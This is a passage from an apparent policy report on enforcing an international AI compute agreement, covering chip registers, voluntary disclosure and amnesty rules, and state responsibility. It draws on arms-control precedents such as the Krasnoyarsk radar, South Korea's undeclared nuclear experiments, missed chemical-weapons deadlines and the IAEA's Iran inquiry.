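| | Party reported it first | Inspectors found it |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest error** | The party corrects its register and faces no penalty | Inspectors recount similar chips at the party's other sites |
| **Deliberate or reckless violation** | The political body may make a finding, but the party keeps its vote if it gives full access | The political body may make a finding and suspend the party's vote |

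To make the top left cell credible, the agreement could set a correction window, for example seven days from the discovery of an error. Mistyped serial numbers could be reported in a quarterly list like the one BIS accepts. If chips were missing, the declaring party would have to give notice at once, report their locations within ten days and explain the cause within 30. BIS's 180 days would be far too long, because 600 missing H100s could provide 2.6 million GPU-hours in that time, enough for nine banned training runs.

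First declarations deserve more generous treatment. BIS's policy on company takeovers is a precedent. If a buyer uncovers, corrects and discloses violations that the acquired business committed before the sale, BIS typically ignores them when it settles later cases against the buyer. A government compiling its first chip register would be in a similar position, because it would inherit companies' records from before the rules existed.

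Negotiators could offer an amnesty for six months after the initial register is due. It would cover wrong counts and unregistered chips, provided the party let inspectors scan the chips and accounted for their use since the agreement took effect. A new government that inherited a false declaration, as Syria's did, could get its own amnesty period. A second general amnesty would be a mistake, because parties that expected one would delay their corrections until it came.

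The agreement could also bar any adverse inference from a prompt correction. Inspectors could then use the facts in the correction, but could not cite it as evidence that a party had meant to deceive. If a party reported 600 missing chips, inspectors should search for the chips as thoroughly as if they had found the gap themselves. No treaty could stop foreign intelligence agencies from drawing their own conclusions, but the rule could still bind the inspectorate's reports and the political body's findings.

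A generous window would also make the remaining gaps more informative, as strict record-keeping rules would. If honest parties with patchy records reported five of every six gaps and cheats reported none, only 5% of honest parties would have an unreported gap, instead of 30%. Finding an unreported gap would then raise an initial 5% suspicion of cheating to 49%, instead of 14%.

Companies would make many of the errors, so each party could promise in its own law to reduce fines for operators that report their mistakes. Operators should send these reports to the inspectorate and their government at the same time, so that an embarrassed government could not suppress them. A whistleblower's report should not earn the party any credit. OFAC similarly gives a company no credit if an employee makes the disclosure without senior management's approval.

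### Late and partial disclosures

A party could keep quiet about missing chips until it heard that inspectors were coming, then report them an hour before the inspection. OFAC limits this tactic by giving credit only for disclosures made before, or at the same time as, any US government agency discovers the violation or a similar one. Industry groups asked it to give credit to everyone who reported in good faith. OFAC refused because it could not tell good faith from bad, and it preferred a clear rule based on whether it would have learned of the violation anyway.

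Chip inspectors would struggle to judge a party's motives for disclosing an error, so the agreement should set a clear cut-off for credit. Disclosure could stop earning credit once inspectors ask about the matter or give notice of a visit. A party that reports a discrepancy because it expects a routine scan next month should still receive credit, since regular scans are partly meant to encourage such reports.

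One part of OFAC's rule would work badly for chips. A company gets no credit for disclosing a blocked or rejected transaction if a third party, such as a bank, is required to report it and does so, even if the company reported first. If an agreement required suppliers to report every sale, a similar rule could deny credit for almost every unregistered chip. The export rule seems better because a disclosure can count unless the government has both learned of the matter from another source and begun an inquiry (BIS 2013).

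A party might also admit a small error to hide a large violation, for example by reporting 50 missing chips to appear honest while hiding 5,000 elsewhere. OFAC gives no credit for a disclosure that is misleading or "materially incomplete". An AI agreement could require a party that discloses an error to carry out the same certified search for related errors that it would after a correction prompted by inspectors. If inspectors later found chips that the party had known about but not reported, it would lose its earlier credit and face the penalty for deliberate concealment. An honest party that had missed something could add it before the deadline for its full account.

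Inspectors should also avoid rewarding an admission with fewer checks. Suppose a party hides 5,050 chips and then reports 50 of them. If the report lowered the chance of inspectors finding the other 5,000 chips from 50% to 20%, it would cut the party's expected penalty for hiding them by 60%.

An amnesty should not cover banned training runs. Otherwise, a party could complete a run, report it the next day and keep the model. The agreement could require the party to delete the model in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained. Refusing all credit for disclosure would give the party no reason to come forward, so a reduced penalty makes more sense. OFAC similarly halves the starting penalty for voluntary disclosure, even in egregious cases. The party would still have to hand over its logs and let inspectors interview the staff who carried out the run.

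## Intent, seriousness and breach of a treaty

Under international law, a state that breaks a treaty by accident has usually still broken it, even if the other parties treat the mistake leniently. The state's intentions mainly affect how they should respond.

An AI agreement would need separate findings on whether a party broke an obligation, whether it meant to, and how serious the breach was. A government that forgets to register a data centre with 5,000 chips after a change of ministers has committed a serious breach unintentionally, while knowingly entering a false serial number for one broken chip would be a deliberate but minor breach.

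### Responsibility without intent

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) is the most widely used statement of the general rules of state responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Under the articles, a state is responsible if the conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Neither intent nor damage is necessary unless the obligation itself requires it. For example, a state that is obliged by treaty to pass a law breaches the treaty by not passing it, even if nobody is harmed.

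Failing to act can also be a breach. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning other states about mines in its waters. It was enough that Albania knew, or must have known, about them. Similar reasoning could apply to a government that must have known about a large unregistered data centre.

A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaching a treaty, even if that law required the conduct. International law also treats the state as a single body, so one ministry's failure to tell another about a cluster would not excuse a false register.

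Negotiators can choose how much fault a breach requires. Genocide, for example, requires intent, while other obligations may require only reasonable care. The International Law Commission sets no default, so the standard depends on how each obligation is worded. A party that must declare every AI chip on its territory would be responsible for any omission. If it must take all reasonable measures to find and declare them, it would be responsible only for carelessness or worse. The strict duty is easier to apply, because inspectors need only find an undeclared chip. The reasonable-measures duty is fairer to a government whose companies deceive it, but could lead to long arguments about what was reasonable. An agreement could use the strict duty for registered sites, where the government can count the chips, and the reasonable-measures duty for chips that nobody has reported to it.

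### When a breach is material

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a more serious category, material breach, in Article 60. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty without legal grounds or the violation of an essential provision, meaning one that the treaty needs in order to achieve its aims. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one lets the other suspend or end it. If it has more, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a serious breach of a disarmament treaty might.

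Read literally, the definition covers any violation of an essential provision, however small, so one unregistered chip could be a material breach. Lawyers usually read it more narrowly. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, sent to President Reagan in July 1988, came with a staff paper that quoted two interpretations. The International Law Commission thought the breach must be serious but could be of a secondary provision, if that provision had helped persuade a state to join the treaty. The American Law Institute, a body of US legal experts, required a "significant violation" of an essential provision.

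A false declaration could be a material breach even if the party never ran a banned training job. Governments would accept limits on their own AI largely because they could check each other's registers, so accurate registration would be essential to the agreement. Hiding 5,000 chips would then be a significant violation, unlike mistyping a serial number. For cases in between, governments could use the auditors' test of materiality.

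Suspending an AI treaty would be a poor remedy for a breach. If one party completed a secret training run, suspension would free the others to start their own, increasing the danger the treaty exists to prevent. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to set its own consequences for a breach, so negotiators could provide for smaller steps, such as compulsory scans, loss of a vote or the closure of a data centre.

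### What diplomats call a technical violation

"Technical violation" has no agreed legal definition, but diplomats usually use it to mean a breach of a treaty's wording that does little harm. What seems a good example appears in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987), which described Soviet nuclear tests that had released radioactive material beyond the country's borders, contrary to the 1963 test-ban treaty. The releases posed no calculable health risk and had "no apparent military significance". The United States still objected, partly because Soviet officials had rebuffed its attempts to discuss the releases. Reagan thought their refusal cast doubt on Soviet sincerity about arms control in general.

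Governments also use the word "technical" to play down larger breaches. Michael Krepon recalls in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that Russia used it to describe a dispute over new ground-launched cruise missiles. The Obama and Trump administrations both rejected this description, and the United States announced in 2019 that it would leave the treaty banning such missiles. Goldschmidt argues that failing to declare nuclear material is not a small technical mistake, and that it must count as noncompliance if it lasts for years or is deliberately concealed.

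An AI agreement could prevent some of these arguments by listing what counts as technical. The list might include a mistyped serial number, the wrong rack within the right building, or a report filed two days late, as long as inspectors could still find every chip and the error hid no prohibited use. A knowingly false entry should never qualify, however few chips it involved.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

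In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only 0.2 grams, with an average uranium-235 content of about 10%, although some of it reached 77%. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also describes a 1982 experiment to separate plutonium from reactor-irradiated uranium. That uranium contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

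South Korea had clearly broken its obligations by not reporting the experiments, the nuclear material they used or the design of the enrichment facilities. In 1983 it had also told the IAEA that the fuel assembly from the plutonium experiment was unirradiated material that it had discarded.

It was much less clear whether the government had meant to break its obligations. The government said it had neither known about nor authorised the experiments. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute did not tell its own ministry about the laser work until late June 2004. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004) cites a diplomatic source who said higher officials had probably known, because the work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and because of past efforts to deceive the IAEA. South Korea had twice refused to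 let inspectors visit its laser centre, and said the laser programme used no nuclear material. But the IAEA had requested the visits as a voluntary measure, and the officials who refused them may have believed that no nuclear material was used.

In November the Board of Governors expressed "serious concern" but made no finding of noncompliance. The chair noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea had cooperated and that there was no sign the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). Goldschmidt adds that politics played a dominant role. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more severe. The Board seems to have based its decision on the quantities, South Korea's cooperation and politics, without establishing what senior officials knew.

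Small quantities and cooperation are good reasons for a mild response, but not for avoiding a finding of noncompliance. Goldschmidt proposed that the Board find South Korea in noncompliance, commend its cooperation and inform the Security Council without seeking a penalty. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, wanted the Council to praise South Korea's openness and declare punishment unnecessary, which would have shown North Korea a peaceful way out of its own dispute. IPS News called the contrast between the Board's decision and its treatment of Iran evidence of a politically motivated double standard.

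South Korea may also have received too much credit for its openness. The IAEA found traces of plutonium in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit the plutonium experiment until March 2004. It disclosed the laser work while filing the broader declaration that its new Additional Protocol required.

The experiments may also have been more serious than the quantities suggest. Wolfsthal thought that, taken together, the work had given South Korean scientists the experience they would need to produce material for a weapon. Similarly, a secret AI experiment might use a few hundred GPU-hours, far below any limit, and show researchers how to train a dangerous model with much less compute.

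### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. It allowed each to build large early-warning radars, but only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty allowed.

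The Soviet explanation did not fit the Krasnoyarsk radar. Reagan told Congress that the radar closed a major gap in Soviet coverage against missiles. Soviet officials knew that it broke the treaty. Katayev (1986) conceded in an internal note that its inward orientation contradicted the treaty. In *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) complained that the United States had similar radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty. In October 1989 Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

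The violation was deliberate, but apparently not for the reason many Americans feared. Krepon cites two former Soviet arms control experts who wrote that cost was decisive. A site in the far north would have complied with the treaty, but it had brutal weather and no infrastructure. A state can therefore break a rule knowingly without trying to defeat its purpose. Similarly, a company that left chips off a register to save money on paperwork would be acting deliberately, but would be less alarming than one that did so to hide a banned training run.

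American officials mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether to call them a material breach. According to the July 1988 paper that Powell sent to Reagan, every agency considered the restriction essential because such radars took years to build, so their construction would give early warning of a national missile defence. Most officials thought the radar met the definition of a material breach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, disagreed, according to a later memorandum from Powell (1988). Secretary of State George Shultz opposed any declaration because it would suggest that the United States was preparing to leave the treaty. Supporters replied that if the government would not declare a breach in so clear a case, it could hardly declare one in a more doubtful case.

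At the 1988 review of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Reagan decided against declaring the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a material breach. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called the radar a "significant violation of a central element" and reserved the right to take stronger action later. It also ruled out any new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, which the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1989.

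The choice of words depended mainly on politics and the available remedy. Declaring a material breach would have let the United States suspend parts of the treaty, but no agency had proposed doing so. Refusing to sign the next treaty put pressure on the Soviet Union without endangering the existing one. Pride may have slowed the process. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the Americans were determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were equally determined not to make. In an AI case, inspectors should first press for access to the chips and an end to the prohibited work, and seek any admission of guilt later.

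### Missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention originally required its members to destroy their chemical weapons by April 2007, and allowed extensions of up to five years. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) examines what happened when the United States, Russia and Libya were going to miss the final deadline of 29 April 2012. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its 28,000 tons, and Russia about 60% of its 40,000 tons. In Libya, equipment had failed, UN sanctions had blocked the import of parts, and civil war had broken out.

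Destroying the weapons was one of the convention's main purposes, and Russia still had about 16,000 tons, so the delay could look like a material breach. But the Executive Council did not consider the convention's formal sanctions article viable. In December 2011 the Conference let the three countries keep destroying their stockpiles under continued monitoring, and they submitted plans with completion dates. Iran objected that the decision did not recognise the noncompliance or set a firm time limit. Asada describes the arrangement as an informal noncompliance procedure.

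The outcome seems to have depended on both openness and politics. Inspectors already knew about the declared stocks, and the United States had warned in 2006 that it did not expect to finish on time. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stocks, were also among the most powerful members, so a vote to penalise them would have been difficult. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

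Albania's case was smaller, involving 16 tons of chemical weapons. Two days before its 2007 deadline for destroying them, Albania gave notice that it would be late. Its incinerator had reportedly burned out. Albania finished destroying the weapons by July. Asada writes that Albania "technically violated" its obligation, but suggests that the case may have involved force majeure, a legal excuse for events beyond a state's control.

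An AI agreement could tolerate some lateness if inspectors knew where the hardware was. Suppose a party promised to move 100,000 H100s into monitored buildings by a deadline but moved only 90,000. The other 10,000 could complete a banned training run in 28 hours, so an extension would be safe only if inspectors could keep them switched off.

### Managing or punishing noncompliance

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They thought most violations happen because the wording is ambiguous, governments lack the capacity to comply, or changes take longer than expected. They favoured managing these problems through clearer rules, more openness and practical help rather than sanctions, which they considered usually costly and ineffective.

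The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They called an agreement "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. States have more to gain from cheating on a deep agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement.

As with voluntary disclosure, the penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the chance of detection. If a banned training run is worth $100 million to a party, the penalty must cost that party at least $200 million when the chance of detection is 50%, and at least $5 billion when it is 2%. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that weak verification may lead a state to cheat first because it expects others to cheat. This assumes that each state would rather cheat than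 be the only one to comply, or at least that states have little trust in one another.

Both theories probably apply to AI, but to different obligations. A limit on training would be a deep commitment, because leading developers would otherwise train much larger models. Keeping a chip register is mostly administrative work, in which ambiguity and incompetence can easily cause errors. Help would fix many of these errors, but it would do little to deter a government that wanted to complete a secret training run.

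The cases do not clearly favour either theory. Libya's delay and Albania's broken incinerator fit the management view. Krasnoyarsk fits the enforcement view better, because Soviet officials understood the rule and broke it anyway. They agreed to correct the violation after the United States withheld a treaty they wanted.

Governments can also combine the two approaches. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a party can report its own difficulties and receive help. According to Asada, Russia asked for extra time in 1994, and the other parties' response arguably included restrictions on its trade. An AI agreement could begin with help and add penalties if a party ignored the plan it had accepted.

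### An operator that hides chips from its government

Suppose a company keeps 2,000 H100s in an unregistered building and its government files a register that leaves them out. The chips could complete a banned training run in under six days, so the omission is serious whoever is responsible for it.

If the government has a strict duty to declare every chip, it has broken that duty. The inaccurate register counts as the state's own act, though the company's actions may not. If the duty is only to take reasonable measures, inspectors would have to examine how the government looked for unregistered chips before finding a breach.

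The company clearly meant to deceive, but the government may not have known. Inspectors could look for several signs.

| What to examine | Suggests the government did not know | Suggests it knew or chose not to look |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checks | It regularly compared import records with the register | It ignored warnings from suppliers or staff |
| Resources | The company used an ordinary building and its own money | The site needed public land, state funds or special import permits |
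| Beneficiaries | Only the company used the results | A ministry or state laboratory used them |
| Response | It secured the chips and let inspectors question the staff | It delayed access and let the company remove equipment |

None of these signs is conclusive. A state laboratory might buy a model without knowing how the company trained it, and a government that knew all along might prosecute the company to protect itself.

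Inspectors should secure the chips without waiting to learn whether the government knew, because the danger is the same either way. The penalty for the party can depend on the answer. If the government did not know and cooperated fully, the political body could record a breach but impose no penalty, much as Goldschmidt proposed for South Korea. The company could still face prosecution at home.

This leniency could encourage governments to let companies cheat for them. To discourage that, the agreement could require every party to make hiding chips a crime, compare supplier records with its register and protect whistleblowers. A government that did none of these things would be in breach even if it didn't know about the hidden chips. If a second company in the same country later hid chips in the same way, the government would find it much harder to show that it had taken reasonable measures.

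### A government that neglects its registry

Suppose a country has 20,000 H100s but only three people to maintain its register. They file updates late, and inspectors cannot match 1,000 chips to any entry. Nobody appears to be hiding anything, but over 90 days those chips could provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours, enough for more than seven banned training runs.

The government would probably be in breach under either wording, since three people are unlikely to count as reasonable measures. A lack of staff would rarely count as force majeure, because a government controls its own budget. Poverty would also usually be a weak excuse. At $31,000 each, the chips would have cost about $620 million, while 20 registry staff at $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about 0.3% of that. The government could also charge the owners a registration fee.

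Help would still be the best first response, because it would reduce the danger faster than a penalty would. The inspectorate could supply software and lend staff while its own inspectors scanned every site. There is a precedent for helping a country that has broken its obligations. According to Asada, the OPCW's Council urged members in 2012 to help Libya destroy its chemical weapons, soon after Libya had disclosed some it had never declared.

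The help should come with a written plan and dates, such as ten trained staff within two months and a complete recount within three. Until then, chips that inspectors cannot match to an owner should stay switched off. If the government accepted the software but hired nobody and missed every date, the political body could reasonably treat the continuing neglect as deliberate, even without evidence that anyone had decided to hide a chip.

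## Closing a file with questions unanswered: Iran

Governments sometimes end an inquiry before inspectors have resolved their questions. In December 2015 the IAEA's Board closed its inquiry into whether Iran had tried to design nuclear weapons, although the agency did not believe several of Iran's answers. Within four years inspectors were asking about the same programme again, and in June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance for the second time.

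### From the 2005 finding to the road map

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group described nuclear facilities that Iran had not declared. Inspectors confirmed some of this and uncovered other secret work, and on 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance. The UN Security Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Iran and the IAEA settled most of the open questions under a work plan agreed in 2007. The main one left concerned what the agency called "possible military dimensions", signs that Iran had worked on a bomb as well as on nuclear fuel.

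In November 2011 the IAEA set out its evidence in 12 areas, from detonators to missile design. Ten rounds of talks over the next year and a half achieved nothing. In 2013 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a series of practical steps, which eventually numbered 18. Iran completed all 15 that concerned its declared programme, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three that concerned weapons.

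That month Iran concluded a nuclear deal with six world powers, accepting limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. It also signed a road map with the IAEA for settling the weapons questions by the end of the year:

1. Iran would send written explanations by 15 August.
2. The IAEA would review them and send questions by 15 September.
3. Meetings and visits would finish by 15 October.
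4. The Director General would give the Board a final assessment by 15 December.

These deadlines applied only to activities. The road map "aimed at" resolving the issues but did not require the IAEA to be satisfied, so Iran could meet every deadline with answers that inspectors did not believe.

### What Iran answered

Iran kept to the schedule. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) compares Iran's answers with the evidence.

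| Question | Iran's answer | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a coordinated weapons effort? | No, though it confirmed much of the information about the organisations involved | Yes, before the end of 2003 |
| Why did it develop very precise detonators? | To prevent accidents with explosives, and later for oil and gas wells | They had features relevant to a bomb, but other uses were growing |
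| What was a suspect building at the Parchin military site for? | Storing chemicals used to make explosives | The evidence did not support this |
| Did it model nuclear explosions on computers? | Never | Yes, before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but incompletely |

Inspectors could test some of these answers. Iran listed five accidents to support its account of the detonators, but they did not fit the period and were unrelated to the detonator programme. It then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.

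The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests in a building at Parchin in 2000. It asked for access in February 2012. Over the following years, satellite images showed Iran replacing parts of the building's walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. When the Director General entered the building in September 2015, there was no chamber. Samples showed none of the chemicals that Iran said it had stored there. They contained two particles of what seemed to be processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

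The agency had learned nothing new since 2011 in three of the 12 areas. Overall, it judged that the weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, and it saw no credible sign of such work after 2009.

### The decision to close

The Board adopted the IAEA resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015) by consensus on 15 December 2015. In it, the Board noted that all the activities in the road map had taken place on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board closed the item because the process was complete, although Iran had not explained everything. It also decided that whether its earlier resolutions on Iran stayed in force would depend on inspectors confirming Iran's first steps under the deal.

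John Kerry, the US secretary of state, gave the main argument for closure in *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015). He welcomed the chance to concentrate on verifying the deal, which prohibited any return to the weapons work. According to the IAEA, most of that work had ended 12 years earlier, while Iran's ability to enrich uranium was a present concern. Under the deal, Iran would apply the Additional Protocol, give early notice of new facilities and accept extra monitoring equipment. Insisting on a full history might have deprived inspectors of all this. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran's Nuclear Past, Not its Future* (2015) points out that the Board also told the IAEA to pursue any concerns that arose later.

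Critics thought the Board had settled for too little. Murphy and Nasralla (2015), in *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*, quote the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, which said Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file. Closing it risked setting a bad precedent, because Iran had altered a suspect building while inspectors waited to see it. According to USIP's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work*, Iran's foreign minister claimed that the resolution showed the peaceful nature of his country's programme, although the assessment behind it described a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) records that Iran complained to the IAEA's General Conference in 2022 about the return of "old allegations which were closed in 2015".

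The other danger was an uncertain baseline, because inspectors began monitoring the deal without knowing what material or equipment remained from the weapons programme. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had kept some of it in a Tehran warehouse from 2009 to 2018, including when the Board closed the item.

Closing the file still seems to have been a reasonable trade. Iran kept its commitments until July 2019, more than a year after the United States left the deal, and the access that came with the deal helped inspectors find evidence they had missed.

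### Uranium at undeclared sites

In 2018 Israel took an archive of documents on Iran's old weapons programme out of the country. The IAEA (2018) responded on 1 May by restating its 2015 assessment. But it reviewed all its information over the next year and then had new questions about four places Iran had never declared.

Inspectors visited three of the sites in 2019 and 2020, using their rights under the Additional Protocol, and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran had resumed applying the protocol because of the nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. If the Board had kept its inquiry open but the deal had failed, inspectors might not have had the right to make these visits.

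A report of February 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sets out what the agency thinks happened at the four sites:

- At Lavisan-Shian, Iran drilled a disc of uranium metal into flakes and processed them. It levelled the site in 2003 and 2004, so inspectors saw no point in a new visit.
- At Marivan, it carried out explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors.
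- Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of its buildings in 2004.
- Turquzabad was the warehouse. Containers from Varamin ended up there, and Iran began scraping the ground in November 2018, three months before inspectors took samples.

The particles at Turquzabad included natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. The work at Varamin could not explain all of these types, so some of the contamination must have come from elsewhere.

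Iran said there had been no nuclear activity or storage at Varamin or Turquzabad. It suggested that someone had contaminated the sites to incriminate it, but gave no evidence. In 2025 Iran wrote that its security services had found further clues of sabotage. It also said it had dismantled all the containers at Turquzabad, whereas the IAEA thought some had been removed intact in 2018. Iran promised information on where the dismantled containers had gone, but by February 2025 it had not provided any.

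### The gap at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory

The IAEA was also trying to account for uranium from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, where Iranian scientists had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. The agency had noticed this gap before the 2015 closure and decided it was too small to matter.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | Inspectors found a possible gap of several kilograms in the laboratory's records |
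| 2014 | The IAEA looked again and judged the gap to be within measurement uncertainty |
| March 2022 | Iran dissolved waste and metal from the laboratory at a conversion plant. It declared 302.7 kg of uranium, but inspectors' figure did not match |
| February 2024 | Iran corrected its reports, and the IAEA considered the plant's discrepancy rectified |
| May 2024 | The IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the gap at the laboratory |
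| August and September 2024 | The IAEA told Iran that this gap was larger than it had first said |
| October 2024 | Iran rejected the result and withdrew its corrections, so the plant's discrepancy was open again |

The correction of February 2024 balanced the plant's records but moved the discrepancy back to the laboratory. The same could happen with chips. Suppose one data centre reports sending 1,000 chips to another, which receives 990. If the party corrects the shipment to 990, the second site's records balance, but the party must now account for the other ten chips at the first site. Inspectors should therefore trace every correction back to the site that sent the chips.

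The same gap was within measurement error in 2014 but not in 2024, probably because dissolved uranium is much easier to measure than uranium scattered through solid waste. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% for separate waste storage and 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication. On 302.7 kg, these would give standard errors of about 76 kg and 0.9 kg. A gap of 10 kg would be undetectable with the first and about 11 standard errors with the second. These figures are only illustrative, because the 302.7 kg included metal as well as waste.

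The 2015 assessment had relied on the weaker measurement. It concluded that any nuclear material available to the weapons programme would have been within the accounts' margin of error. The accounts therefore could not show whether the programme had a small amount of material or none.

Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, report that the laboratory made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal. This would contain only some 70 grams of uranium-235, far below the 25 kg in a significant quantity for a bomb. The metal was still important because of its use. The IAEA thinks the flakes at Lavisan-Shian came from it and went into devices that supply neutrons to start a nuclear explosion.

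Inspectors could use the gap in the laboratory accounts to estimate how much uranium was missing, but not to find where it had gone. They could tell from the particles where uranium had been, but not how much. Iran could dispute the gap by revising its own figures, but that would not account for the particles, so it had to explain how they got there.

A missing chip serial number is like the gap at the laboratory, and a power reading typical of AI training in an unregistered building is like the particles. Either is much stronger evidence if inspectors can connect it to the other, as the IAEA tried to do by tracing the metal to Lavisan-Shian.

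### Resolved, no longer outstanding and closed

The IAEA stopped pursuing two of the four sites before it had a full account of either. It described them as "no longer outstanding at this stage", which does not mean that it had resolved the questions about them or that the Board had closed those questions.

| Status | Who decides | What it means | Example from Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The inspectorate | It accepts the explanation | Particles enriched to 83.7% at the Fordow plant |
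| No longer outstanding at this stage | The inspectorate | It has stopped asking for now, but its assessment has not changed | Lavisan-Shian and Marivan |
| Closed by decision | The political body | The item is off the agenda, whatever inspectors think of the answers | The weapons questions in 2015 |

The two sites reached this status for different reasons. In 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan. It gave too little information about Lavisan-Shian. In January 2022 the IAEA decided that further effort there was unlikely to help, because Iran had levelled the site and so much time had passed. Inspectors cannot investigate forever, but stopping because the evidence is gone rewards a state for destroying it. A separate label, such as "cannot be resolved", would be better for cases where the party itself removed the evidence.

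The wording has political consequences. In its June 2025 resolution, the Board wrote that it would not need to act on the issues once the IAEA could report them as no longer outstanding. A state could therefore end the political pressure without resolving the question. Despite that label, the Board still cited Lavisan-Shian in the same resolution as a place where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material.

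### The second finding of noncompliance

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of all past and present issues, and the agency delivered it on 31 May 2025. Grossi, the agency's head, summarised its conclusions in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Varamin, Marivan, Turquzabad and possibly other places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material, and the agency could not tell whether that material was still outside its control. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the IAEA also saw no credible sign that such a programme was still under way.

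Iran argued that the IAEA was reopening the weapons inquiry that the Board had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association found this unconvincing because inspectors had a duty to account for nuclear material whatever its history, and Iran could answer their questions without confessing to a weapons programme. The association seems right to separate accounting for material from investigating weapons work. The Board can decide to stop discussing why a state once had some uranium, but that decision doesn't establish where the uranium is now.

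Experts disagreed about what the Board should do next. Albright and colleagues wanted it to find Iran in noncompliance and refer the case to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had broken its obligations but opposed a resolution while Iran and the United States were negotiating, because Iran would probably respond by expanding its programme or cooperating less.

The Board's resolution of 12 June, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), rests on two grounds, as the Board's action against North Korea did in 1993. It found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 were noncompliance, and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The first ground concerned Iran's conduct after the new questions arose, so the Board did not have to overturn its decision of 2015. The Board put off the formal report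 to the Security Council, a delay that the United States, Britain, France and Germany called a "final opportunity" for Iran.

Iran announced a new enrichment plant the same day. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 21 June. The attacks left Iran almost no time to use its final opportunity, though the dates do not show that the finding led to them.

### Verification after the attacks

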